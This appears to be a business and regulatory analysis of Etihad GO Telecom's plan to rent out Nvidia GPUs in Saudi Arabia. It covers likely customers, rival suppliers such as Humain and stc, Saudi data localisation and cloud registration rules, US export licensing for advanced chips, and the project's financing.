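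Providers can also sign up customers before they build. Saudi Telecom and Humain made the first 250 MW of a planned joint venture conditional on customer contracts, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Telecom Company and Humain Sign MoU to Develop 1 GW* (2025). Zankore, a GPU cloud company in Indonesia, secured customers for about 200 MW that it plans to open in the first half of 2027. Its largest shareholder is the Qatari telecom group Ooredoo, whose chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Hancock that Zankore could choose tenants partly by the strength of their balance sheets. Tenants' finances matter because a customer that goes bankrupt leaves the provider with idle GPUs, possibly when demand is weak everywhere.

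No customer for Go's GPUs is confirmed, but one large contract would considerably reduce the risk that they sit idle. In the middle case of 464 GPUs, for example, if a ministry reserved 256 for three years, Go would have to find customers for only the other 208.

### Why a telecom operator might rent out GPUs

As a telecom operator, Go already has part of what a GPU cloud needs. It sells companies dedicated circuits, which could connect a customer's office to the GPUs it rents without using the public internet. The bank's example suggests that these circuits offer only a modest speed advantage, since an ordinary business line can move a large model in minutes. Privacy and reliability may matter more, especially when a bank's staff use the model all day.

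Go's existing customers could be a bigger advantage. Go already works for the Ministry of Health and the National Guard's hospitals, so it has account managers who know these institutions and how they buy. It can add GPU charges to invoices it already sends, though its billing system would first need accurate data from the cluster. Its local engineers could also visit a customer's office, which few foreign cloud companies can do as easily.

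Operators often lack the software to share GPUs securely among unrelated customers, and people who can run it. Finding a faulty GPU in the middle of a training job is different from repairing a phone network. Saudi Arabia subsidizes some of the necessary staff training. MCIT offers to cover up to 75% of training costs for large companies and up to 90% for small and medium-sized ones, and its catalogue includes a 12-week course for AI data center engineers. That could help Go staff its data hall, but engineers who can build a secure cloud platform usually need years of experience. Go could instead license the platform and pay for it out of its rental income.

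Small purchasing scale is another weakness, because a buyer of a few dozen servers has little power to negotiate prices or early delivery. Humain, by contrast, has AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco as partners in a joint venture that plans up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030.

In the United Arab Emirates, the operator e& UAE deals with these gaps through a partner. Under a service announced in July 2026, Core42, a cloud company in the Emirati technology group G42, supplies the GPUs and other AI chips, the cloud platform and specialists who help customers set up their projects. The operator provides the private connections, customer relationships and support, and sells GPU capacity and connectivity together as GPU Connect (e&, 2026). Customers can order through their usual account managers, with no capital investment or egress fees.

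This arrangement probably spares e& most of the risk of idle GPUs, since Core42 provides the hardware. But the companies haven't published how they share revenue, and e& may have promised Core42 a minimum amount of business. e& presumably also gives up some of the income an owner would keep. Go has chosen to buy its own hardware, so it keeps more of the income but takes on more risk.

Ooredoo is taking an owner's risk on a far larger scale, with a 49% stake in Zankore and an initial commitment of $800 million over five years. Nvidia contributes computing expertise and Nokia contributes networking, so Ooredoo doesn't have to develop either alone. Zankore will get the space for its first 200 MW from several data center companies in Indonesia, so it won't have to construct buildings before it can serve customers.

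Zankore also plans to use software that tracks how much power its GPUs actually draw, so it can run more of them on the same electricity supply. Data centers set aside enough power for every GPU to run at its peak, but many GPUs draw less most of the time. Zankore expects the software to provide up to 40% more computing power. In Go's middle case, a 40% increase would mean power for about 650 GPUs instead of 464. Go would have to buy the additional GPUs, and the gain would be smaller if its customers kept their GPUs busy.

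Ooredoo first tested the business through its Indonesian affiliate, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which became an Nvidia cloud partner about two years before Ooredoo made this commitment. The affiliate's GPU cloud earned $28 million in 2025 and $33 million in the first half of 2026. It has $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion in contracted future revenue, Hancock reports. Earning that much would take 18 to 23 years at the pace of early 2026, so most of it must depend on capacity that was not yet earning money. Fakhroo expected the affiliate to run about 28 MW of GPUs by the third quarter of 2026, some 23 times Go's middle case.

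## Who in Saudi Arabia might rent from Go

Go's most likely customers are Saudi government bodies, hospitals and banks. Saudi rules require some of them to keep data in the country and make it harder for others to send it abroad, so they have good reason to use local GPUs. But much larger suppliers are also installing GPUs in the kingdom. Go's main advantage is that its cluster is small enough for a few steady customers to fill most of it.

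### Three kinds of local control

Suppliers often advertise local computing as "sovereign", which can mean several things. Data residency means the data physically stays in a country. Legal control concerns which country's courts and authorities can order someone to hand over the data. Sovereign compute is computing power that a country's own institutions can control and rely on, though sources differ on how much control this takes. A server in Riyadh that belongs to Go, uses American chips and runs foreign software meets some of these criteria better than others.

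The server provides data residency only if every copy of the data stays in Saudi Arabia, including backups and any logs that a foreign software company might receive while helping Go fix a fault.

Legal control is harder to judge. Go is a Saudi company, so Saudi courts can give it orders about the data it holds. American authorities have less direct power over Go, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018 they can make providers under US jurisdiction hand over data they control, even from servers abroad. Dell and Nvidia don't control a customer's files merely because they made the machine. But if an American company ran Go's cloud platform remotely and could open those files, it might have to hand them over. So a bank should ask who holds the administrator passwords and encryption keys, as well as where the server is.

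MCIT promotes a Global AI Hub Law to data center investors that would let private providers host customers' data under the laws of the customers' home country, and let foreign governments set up data centers with diplomatic immunity. It is unconfirmed whether the law is in force. A foreign bank's records in such a hub would be stored in Saudi Arabia, but Saudi courts would have little power over them.

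Whether Go's server counts as sovereign compute depends on the definition. Go would decide who uses it and could keep it running without a foreign cloud company's consent. But Go would depend on Nvidia for replacement GPUs and software updates, and on US permission to import more chips. Strategy&, PwC's strategy consulting business, notes in a 2026 paper on Gulf computing needs that the region depends on foreign supply chains each time it replaces its hardware. It recommends that governments keep reserves of GPUs and sign long-term contracts with several chipmakers.

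### Which data has to stay in the kingdom

The data a Saudi organization may send abroad depends on the type of organization and how sensitive the data is. Government bodies sort their data into four levels by the harm that disclosure could cause. RMG's *Data Managment Solutions* lists these levels as top secret for high potential impact, secret for medium, restricted for low and public for none. Other Saudi documents call the restricted level "confidential". A hospital's visiting hours would be public, while a patient's file would probably be at least confidential.

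The Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates cloud services. Its *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations* (2023) bar both cloud providers and their customers from sending Saudi government agencies' data out of the kingdom in any form unless a law or regulation specifically allows it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations including data localisation requirements*. This is the strongest legal reason for a ministry to rent GPUs in Saudi Arabia. A software company working for the ministry probably couldn't avoid the ban by renting a server in Frankfurt, because the ban covers cloud customers too.

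MCIT's older *KSA Cloud First Policy* (2020) has a similar effect. It requires clouds that serve the government to keep all their data inside Saudi Arabia. It also bars civilian government bodies from buying or building new data centers, with a few exceptions. Secret and top secret data has to go to a government cloud, or to a commercial one that the National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) has cleared for all four classification levels. Whether MCIT has revised the policy since 2020 is unconfirmed.

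The NCA's *Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2024) bind government bodies, private companies that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure, and the clouds that serve them. They don't apply to a cloud that serves only individuals and other private companies, but they would apply to Go if it had even one ministry as a customer. Go would then have to meet 37 main controls and 94 subcontrols, which include filling cybersecurity posts in its Saudi data centers with Saudi nationals and periodically vetting everyone with access to the cloud's systems.

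The controls no longer require data to stay in Saudi Arabia. The 2020 version required this in two places, one covering storage, processing and disaster recovery and the other covering monitoring and support. The NCA deleted both requirements in 2024 and now refers organizations to the National Data Management Office, part of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). Some sellers still describe the controls as a residency rule. *What is NCA CCC-2 and which workloads does it govern?*, a marketing page from the cloud company MomentumX, lists local hosting of sensitive work as one of the controls' requirements.

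The NCA also dropped the local hosting requirement from its general cybersecurity controls in 2024. The law firm Bird & Bird cautions in *KSA* that other rules, such as CST's cloud regulations, may still require local hosting. The change therefore makes little difference for government data, but it may give private operators of critical infrastructure more freedom to use a foreign cloud.

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, fully enforceable since September 2024, applies to nearly every organization that handles the personal data of people in the kingdom. Organizations can transfer that data abroad under conditions such as adequate protection in the receiving country or approved contract terms. Under the Saudi central bank's cybersecurity framework, banks should also use clouds in the kingdom unless the central bank explicitly approves one abroad.

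| Rule | Whom it binds | Data it covers | Can the data go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST cloud regulations (2023) | Cloud providers and customers | Government data, for the transfer ban | Only if a law or regulation specifically allows it |
| Cloud First Policy (2020) | Civilian government bodies | All four levels | No |
| NCA cloud controls (2024) | Government bodies, critical infrastructure operators and their clouds | All four levels | The controls no longer decide this |
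| Personal Data Protection Law | Nearly all organizations | Personal data | Yes, under conditions |

A Saudi startup with no government data or critical infrastructure can therefore rent GPUs in Europe or the United States, as long as it handles personal data properly. It may do so if Go charges too much.

### The registration Go needs

Go has to register with CST to sell cloud services, and its registration class determines which customers it can serve. CST's *Registered Cloud Computing Services Providers* sets out four classes.

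| Class | Private customers | Government data |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | Yes, except the financial sector | None |
| A | Yes | Public |
| B | Yes | Public and confidential |
| C | Yes | Public, confidential, secret and top secret |

CST offers the qualifying class temporarily to companies that want to start a cloud service from a Saudi data center but have not yet met the requirements for full registration. If Go held only this class, it could rent GPUs to a retailer or a software company but not to a bank or a ministry. A hospital that wanted to process confidential government data would need a provider in class B or C.

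Go already has a cloud platform, Go Cloud, so it probably has some form of registration. The class of that registration is one of the most important unknowns about the project, because Go's strongest existing relationships are with public bodies. Registration alone may also not be enough, since a public customer has to check that Go meets the NCA's controls. Those controls require customers to monitor Go's compliance continuously, and the NCA can carry out on-site audits.

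According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Dawn of the Data Centres*, companies that offer services such as space, power and cooling must register as data center providers, and register separately if they also sell cloud services. Go would probably need both registrations if it let customers install their own servers in its hall. However, according to the same law firm's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia*, the cloud rules don't distinguish clearly between types of provider, so it's unclear how some requirements apply.

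### The likely customers

Ministries have the strongest legal reason to use local GPUs, and official policy favors commercial suppliers for much of their work. Under the Cloud First Policy, government bodies should consider approved commercial clouds before government clouds for public and confidential data. When MCIT wrote the policy, the government had more than 400 generally underused data centers, and MCIT wanted to replace them with fewer, larger ones.

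However, under the policy, government bodies should also prefer finished software to development platforms, and platforms to rented machines. Plain GPU rental is therefore the last option a ministry should consider. Go might do better by selling ministries complete applications that run on its own GPUs. For instance, Go is developing a system for the Ministry of Health's medical transport vehicles, and could add a model that turns paramedics' spoken notes into written records. Go would then in effect be its own GPU customer. There is no evidence yet that Go plans to do this.

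Hospitals are likely customers because they hold large amounts of sensitive data that AI models can help analyze, such as scans and doctors' notes. Go's communications project for the National Guard covers hospitals in Riyadh, Jeddah, Madinah and Dammam, according to Argaam. The project gives Go contacts there, but it replaces a paging system, which takes no GPUs, so it is weak evidence that the hospitals want to rent any. The plant pest and animal disease center is a more direct lead because Go's subsidiary already advises it on AI platforms, though that contract is small.

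A bank might use GPUs to detect fraud, answer customers' questions or search its own documents. Many of these uses involve personal and financial records that are difficult to send abroad. Banks can also afford to pay for reliability. The government has encouraged cloud use in finance, and MCIT's *Annual Report* (2025) lists a completed program to expand cloud computing among financial technology companies. But Go has announced no bank contract comparable to its public-sector projects, so it would probably start from a weaker position with banks than with public-sector customers.

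Universities need GPUs for research and teaching, often in bursts before a deadline or during a course. Go's partnership at Princess Nourah University is its clearest link to this market. Much academic work uses public data, which a university could process on almost any cloud. Even so, the *Data Classification Policy* of IAU, a Saudi university, requires staff to classify data when they create or receive it. Student records and patient data from a university hospital would be more likely to stay on local machines. Universities often have tight budgets, so Go might have to offer them spare capacity at a discount.

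Saudi Arabia has many startups, but most are small. According to MCIT's annual report, more than 800 startups and early-stage ventures received support and together created over 680 jobs, less than one per company. A few could still become large customers, because venture capitalists invested more than SAR 6.4 billion ($1.7 billion) in Saudi companies in 2025. A startup that trains models can spend much of its funding on GPUs, but it can also switch quickly to a cheaper supplier.

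The same report mentions four large language models and 17 AI applications developed in Saudi Arabia. These are better evidence of GPU demand than the number of startups, since training the models and running the applications both take computing power. How many GPUs they use and who supplies them is unconfirmed. Aramco's supercomputer project suggests that the largest users may not rent at all.

Strategy& estimates that the Gulf states will need 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs by 2028. Its consultants forecast how many tokens AI models in the region will process, converted that into calculations, and worked out how many GPUs those calculations require. They expect running models to create more demand than training them. Such a forecast is very sensitive to its assumptions, and Strategy& calls demand "uncertain and volatile". Strategy& also sells advice to the region's governments and companies.

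Even a large error in that forecast would leave ample demand for a cluster of Go's size. The middle case of 464 GPUs is about 0.1% of the estimated need, and would be only 1% if the true need were a tenth of that estimate. Go's difficulty will be persuading customers to choose it over its rivals.

### National capacity and the rival suppliers

Saudi data centers had a capacity of 440.3 MW at the end of 2025, above the official target of 400 MW, according to MCIT's annual report. The ministry's August 2026 catalogue for investors gives about 470 MW for 2026 on one page and "500MW+" on another. The difference may come from rounding or from what the ministry counted. All these figures include data centers full of ordinary servers, so they don't show how many GPUs are available to rent.

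Humain is the largest rival. In August 2025 it expected to open its first data centers, in Riyadh and Dammam, in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW. It had local approval to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). That is nearly 40 times the number of GPUs in Go's middle case. Humain now plans more than 6 GW and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The company says it is on schedule despite the American war against Iran.

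Much of Humain's capacity is for foreign customers. The unnamed American customer is taking 50 MW of October's 84 MW Nvidia expansion, and Luma has a whole cluster. But Humain also wants Saudi customers. Covington (2025), the law firm that advised the chipmaker Qualcomm on a deal with Humain, describes a plan for 200 MW of Qualcomm systems to run AI models for users including companies and government organizations in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Humain is also working with Microsoft to offer its Arabic language model, Allam, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. A company that only needs an Arabic chatbot may buy access to such a model instead of renting GPUs.

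Saudi Telecom (stc) is a rival to Go in several ways. It is planning a data center joint venture with Humain, which would own 51%, while stc's subsidiary Center3 would own 49%. The Public Investment Fund backs both Humain and stc. MENA TECH's *STC, Humain plan gigawatt AI data centres in Saudi* reports that the venture will start with 250 MW and add more as customers sign contracts. In an earlier account, even the first 250 MW depended on contracts. If the venture builds before customers sign, it will have more reason to offer low prices to fill its space. stc's IT subsidiary, solutions, is also expanding its own cloud.

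Zain KSA, a Saudi mobile operator, resembles Go more closely. In the same week, it announced a major data center deal and cloud services for a large utility (O'Grady, *Zain KSA announces data centre and cloud deals*). The NCA's controls cover critical infrastructure operators such as utilities, so the utility deal shows that a telecom operator can win cloud work from heavily regulated customers. Whether Zain rents out GPUs is unconfirmed.

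DataVolt plans to sell the computing power from its 100 MW NEOM facility to customers abroad. In September 2026 it agreed with Humain to develop 100 MW of a 360 MW site in Oxagon, NEOM's industrial city (Gad, 2026, *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of 360MW AI Data Center in NEOM*). It is unconfirmed whether these are the same 100 MW. If DataVolt keeps to its export plan, it will compete with Go more for chips and engineers than for customers.

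The government also has its own computing. The Cloud First Policy made the National Information Center, now part of SDAIA, the main provider for government data. Its facilities and the planned Hexagon data center have an advantage for secret data. They could also take confidential work from Go if they have spare GPUs and charge agencies little or nothing, but their GPU capacity and prices are unconfirmed.

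Global cloud companies can also keep data in the kingdom. Google has a cloud region, or group of data centers, in Dammam, and Oracle has regions in Jeddah and Riyadh. Microsoft and Amazon have planned others. These companies probably offer far more ready-made software than Go can, and many Saudi engineers already know how to use it. They are weaker on legal control. MomentumX, which sells "sovereign cloud" services from its own data center in Riyadh, argues that the management systems for their Saudi regions often run through foreign jurisdictions. It has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is reasonable for customers who want to avoid American court orders.

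Smaller local suppliers are also entering the market. ACES, a Saudi digital infrastructure company, signed a memorandum of understanding with the engineering company Submer to provide data center services for intensive AI work, according to Telecompaper's *Submer and ACES support Saudi Arabia data centre expansions*. Go may therefore not be the only small Saudi company with suitable facilities.

| Supplier | Capacity | Main customers announced or intended |
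|---|---|---|
| Humain | More than 6 GW planned | Foreign AI companies, Saudi companies and government |
| stc and Humain joint venture | 250 MW at first, up to 1 GW planned | Customers that contract for capacity |
| DataVolt | 100 MW under construction | Foreign customers |
| Zain KSA | Unconfirmed | A large utility |
| Government (Hexagon) | 480 MW planned | Government systems |
| Global clouds | Unconfirmed | Companies and public bodies, depending on registration |
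| Go | 0.7 to 2 MW (estimate) | Saudi customers |

### Is there room for a small supplier?

The owners of large data center projects prefer large customers, which could leave smaller ones for Go. A company that can rent 50 MW to one American customer has little reason to spend weeks helping a hospital set up eight GPUs. Strategy& warns that commercial and export demand could crowd out important government work in the Gulf unless governments reserve capacity for it. If that happened, Saudi institutions might pay extra for a supplier that put them first.

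But the big suppliers could overwhelm Go by diverting only a little capacity to local customers. Humain's October expansion has 34 MW left after the American customer's share, enough for about 13,600 GPUs at 2.5 kW each. A tenth of those GPUs would be nearly three times the number in Go's middle case. Humain can probably charge less, too, because of its purchasing power. Strategy& also warns of overcapacity, which would push companies that had built for export to look for local customers.

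Go is most likely to lose Saudi startups this way. They are sensitive to price, few rules require them to use a local supplier, and their engineers don't need much help. Universities working with public data are in a similar position. Go could still rent to either group when it has idle GPUs, but it would be risky to base the business on them.

Go has a better chance with the hospitals and public bodies it already serves. These customers care about where confidential data goes, may want a private connection, and often need help turning a model into something their staff can use. A lower GPU price matters less to them because GPUs are only part of what they buy. To keep this advantage, Go would need the right CST registration and enough skilled staff. It would also need to win the work before its customers sign long contracts with Humain or stc.

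Go doesn't need many such customers. Five contracts for 64 GPUs each would take up 320 of the 464 GPUs in the middle case, or 69%. Go could therefore plausibly find a niche even if Humain dominates the Saudi market. But losing one of the five would leave another 14% of its GPUs idle.

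## US permission to ship Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia

Go can't rent out its GPUs until they reach Saudi Arabia, and the seller will almost certainly need a US export license to send them. The rule in force since November 19, 2026 has no confirmed exemption for small orders. No public source reports that Go or 3T has a license.

### Why US law applies

US export law covers goods that leave the United States and advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Most of Nvidia's GPUs come from factories in Taiwan that use American machines and software. A GPU could therefore need US permission even if it went from Taiwan to a server factory in another country and then to Riyadh without entering the United States.

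The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and issues the licenses. The exporter is the company that sends a controlled product out of the United States. The end user is whoever finally uses it abroad, and the end use is what they do with it. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Dubai to Riyadh. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one country. Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers can all require a license.

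For Go's order, the exporter is probably Dell and the end user is Go. The end use is renting computing power to customers, which makes the review harder because Go can't name all its future customers.

### From the 2023 controls to the Humain authorization

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the restrictions, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through other countries. The law firm King & Spalding lists Saudi Arabia among the affected destinations, along with the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait.

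In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) replaced that list with a worldwide license requirement. This "AI diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers and controlled the parameters of some advanced AI models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

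For the next 18 months, it was unclear what permission a seller needed to ship GPUs to Saudi Arabia. The diffusion rule had replaced the older country list, and BIS was not enforcing the new requirements. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that this non-enforcement did not cover buyers with a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Read literally, the guidance did not rule out shipping to an ordinary Saudi company without a license.

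In practice, the largest Gulf buyers still obtained US government approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and the Emirati group G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The authorization applies to Humain's own purchases, so Go can't use it.

### The rule in late 2026

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally abolishes the diffusion rule. It adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and restricts remote use of GPUs by companies from embargoed countries. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI to comply with an executive order.

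The license requirement also applies to Saudi Arabia, although it isn't one of the five added countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restores the earlier license requirements for three groups of countries, and King & Spalding lists Saudi Arabia in those groups. Go awarded its contract in the same month, so its servers had probably not shipped before the rule took effect. A 30-day exception covers some shipments already on their way.

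BIS could still change the rule. It is an "interim final" rule, which means it took effect before the public had commented, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

Whether a chip needs a license depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates roughly as follows:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip that works at several levels of precision is rated by its highest total processing performance (TPP) among them. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 (312 × 16). Under the 2023 controls, a data center chip needs a license if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A second test covers smaller chips with high computing power for their area.

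The table gives approximate values calculated from Nvidia's published speeds. The last column is relevant to remote use, which has a separate limit of 12 million TPP.

| GPU | Year introduced | TPP | License needed for Saudi Arabia? | GPUs needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | Probably not under these controls | Not applicable |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | Yes | 2,404 |
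| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | Yes | 760 |
| B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | Yes | 223 |

The limit of 12 million TPP applies to computing power that a data center provides to companies from embargoed countries. It does not exempt small orders from licensing. A Saudi buyer of ten B300s would be far below the limit but would still need a license for the shipment.

The diffusion rule had an exemption for small orders that let a recipient obtain up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 498 B300s, without a license. The 464 GPUs in Go's middle case would have narrowly qualified. The new rule probably removes that exemption. Morrison Foerster reports that it removes several of the diffusion rule's exceptions, and the only one the firm names as surviving is for chip manufacturing. It's unconfirmed whether the new rule has its own small-order exemption, so Go's suppliers would need to check the full text before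 relying on one.

### Following Go's order through the process

The first step is to classify the equipment. Nvidia classifies its GPUs, and Dell classifies the complete servers. A controlled GPU is still subject to export controls when it is inside a server, because computers that contain such chips have their own control category.

Dell then has to find out who will use the servers, where and for what. 3T and Go would supply most of this information, including the data center's address, its owners and the kinds of customers Go expects. The site is still unconfirmed, and an application without an address is unlikely to succeed.

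Under the US export rules, a firm registered in Riyadh counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. Go's large shareholders are easier to identify because it is listed on Tadawul. 3T's owners may be harder to identify. If 3T is the company that belongs to the Midis Group, Dell would need to establish where that group's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

If Dell exports the servers from the United States, it would normally apply for the export license. If 3T buys them from a distributor in another country, the distributor may need a re-export license instead. BIS shares applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. An executive order gives the government 90 days to decide or refer a dispute to the president, but time spent waiting for more information may not count toward that limit. A delay would postpone Go's rental income, so it matters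 whether the 3T contract makes delivery conditional on a license and who pays if none is granted.

A data center can also seek advance approval through a program created by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Suppliers can ship to an approved data center without applying for a license each time. The host country's government has to assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). It is unconfirmed whether the program still accepts applicants. The program would suit a company that expects to buy GPUs for years, but a single license is probably less work for one order of a few dozen servers.

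If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the sale, it can attach conditions. The details of Humain's conditions aren't public. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs certain sales to China, sets conditions that include lists of remote users and customer screening to prevent unauthorized remote access. Those conditions don't automatically apply to Saudi Arabia, but BIS could ask Go for something similar.

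Such reporting could be awkward for Go, because a ministry that chose local GPUs to keep its data under Saudi control might object to having its name sent to an American agency, even if none of its data was sent. Go should therefore tell customers about any reporting conditions before they sign.

Dell would cite the license in its export declaration and keep records of the sale. 3T would bring the servers through Saudi customs, install them and check their serial numbers against the shipping documents. After the handover, Go would have to keep the GPUs at the approved site and use them as the license allows. US officials can ask to inspect them. Go might also need permission to resell the GPUs a few years later, which would limit the possible buyers.

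License applications are generally confidential under US law, and the license would probably be in Dell's name, so the lack of any announcement is weak evidence that no license has been granted. Go's suppliers may already have a license, may be waiting for one, or may not have applied.

### Could Go avoid a license with weaker GPUs?

Go could avoid the requirement only by buying GPUs that are too weak for much of its intended business. Even the six-year-old A100 is slightly above the limit. The V100 is below it but has at most 32 GB of memory, so Go would need five of them just to hold the 70-billion-parameter model that fits on one B300.

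Under the 2023 controls, sellers of chips just below the main limit could notify BIS instead of obtaining a license, and consumer chips had a separate exemption, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Such chips could run small language models or analyze medical images. Whether the November 2026 rule changed either exception is unconfirmed, and nothing suggests that Go plans to use them.

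### GPUs that are already in the kingdom

Go might try to save time by buying GPUs from another company in Saudi Arabia. It would probably still need a license, because the controls also cover transfers within a country. If the seller's license named the seller as the only permitted user, selling the GPUs to Go could violate that license.

BIS has been more lenient about continued use. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains that, under the agency's May 2026 guidance, data centers that had received controlled chips without a valid license could keep using and servicing them until further notice. The guidance does not give Go the right to buy such chips.

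Go could instead rent GPUs from Humain and resell the computing time. Humain, the approved owner, would keep the hardware, so Go would probably not need its own license for it. But Go would depend on its largest competitor, and Humain's license conditions might restrict resale.

### A foreign customer who logs in remotely

Until November 2026, renting computing power to a foreign customer generally didn't count as an export. BIS took that position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best GPUs could therefore legally rent them in another country.

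The new rule closes much of that gap. A seller needs a license if it knows the GPUs will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers data centers "wherever located", so it includes Go's. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restriction as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

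Whether this restriction applies depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. A German carmaker could rent all of Go's GPUs without triggering it, and so could a Saudi bank whose employees log in while traveling in Beijing. The Riyadh office of a Chinese company would count as Chinese.

Go could provide such companies with up to 27 eight-GPU B300 servers without exceeding the limit. In the middle case, Go would have 58 servers, so it would have to rent nearly half of them to such companies to go over. Morrison Foerster's summary suggests that all customers from embargoed countries count toward one total and that linked data centers count together, so Go couldn't safely avoid the limit by dividing one Chinese customer's work between two connected sites.

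Go remains responsible if its business changes later. For example, if it opened with only Saudi customers and then signed a large contract with a Chinese AI company, it would need a license before it went over the limit, even if Dell had handled the original export. BIS would decide such applications case by case. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online store's customers.

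Go's business in Syria could raise the same question. Syria has long been under a US arms embargo. Washington has eased other sanctions since 2025, but whether Syria is still under the embargo is unconfirmed. If it is, computing power that Go provided to the Syrian communications ministry from Riyadh would count toward the limit. Moving GPUs from Riyadh to the planned data centers in Syria would be a re-export and need separate permission.

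### The dispute over selling GPUs to the Gulf

Supporters of controls worry that restricted buyers will get American computing power by smuggling chips or renting them. BIS argues that large-scale access could help such buyers develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. The clearest recent example involves Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Johnson reports that some of those chips may have gone to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes concern that China could also rent Nvidia chips through data centers in Southeast Asia.

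These examples are good evidence that a buyer's name and location are not enough to tell who will use the chips. They are weaker evidence about Saudi Arabia, because neither involves a Saudi data center and the Megaspeed reports concern what may have happened. Saudi Arabia's absence from the five newly restricted countries doesn't show whether chips sold there are likely to reach other users, since sales to the kingdom already fell under the older controls.

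Supporters of sales argue that the United States gains when other countries build their AI industries on American technology. The Trump administration warned in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that countries unable to buy American systems would turn to rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeats part of this argument in its announcement of the new restrictions, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which commits the United States to promoting its technology abroad for legitimate business. In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased controls for the United Arab Emirates, according to a BIS headline. A similar change for Saudi Arabia is unconfirmed.

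The best evidence for allowing exports is the size of Gulf demand. Humain's authorization alone covers about 75 times as many chips as the middle estimate for Go's data center. A ban would cost American companies a lot of revenue, and Chinese suppliers already sell cloud services in the kingdom. But it's harder to show that Saudi buyers would switch to them quickly. Humain announced its first large Nvidia order in May 2025 and waited about six months for permission, which suggests that it valued Nvidia's chips enough to accept the delay.

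Licenses with conditions are a compromise between the two sides, and they make sense for Go. Its cluster would be tiny compared with Humain's, but even the low case of 269 B300s would exceed the amount of computing power that BIS considers significant for a restricted company to have. A license would let the sale proceed while giving BIS a way to check who uses the GPUs.

However, the burden would be heavier for Go than for Humain. Screening customers, keeping records and preparing for inspections take skilled staff whether a company has 464 GPUs or 35,000. Go could reduce the work by renting only to Saudi institutions it already knows.

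## Whether rental income can repay the investment

Go can afford the data center, but rental income may not repay the investment. At late-2026 prices, with the middle estimate of 464 GPUs, Go would recover its money in about five years, and the GPUs may not earn good rent for much longer than that. Repayment depends mostly on the rental price and on utilization, which is the share of available GPU-hours that customers pay for.

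### Go's finances

Go's revenue rose 31% to SAR 1,918 million and its net profit rose 18% to SAR 259 million in the financial year to March 31, 2026, according to Etihad GO Telecom (2026). The 3T contract is worth about 10% of that revenue and 72% of that profit. Saudi Exchange's *Etihad GO Telecom Co* shows that Go ended the year with SAR 594 million in cash, more than three times the contract price. Its cash position since then is unconfirmed.

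Go has little or no bank debt. It had liabilities of SAR 799 million at the end of December 2025, mostly money owed to suppliers. The notes in Etihad GO Telecom's *Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Information* itemize SAR 773 million of this, none of it a bank loan. Any bank debt was therefore at most SAR 26 million, and some of that remainder is probably money owed to employees when they leave.

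Go has not confirmed how it will finance the contract. Paying in cash would be simplest. Go keeps most of its cash in short-term Islamic deposits that return 3.3% to 5.7% a year, so spending SAR 185.9 million would cost it SAR 6 million to 11 million a year in lost income. It could also ask 3T to let it pay in installments, as it did when it settled SAR 245 million owed to a major supplier in five equal payments.

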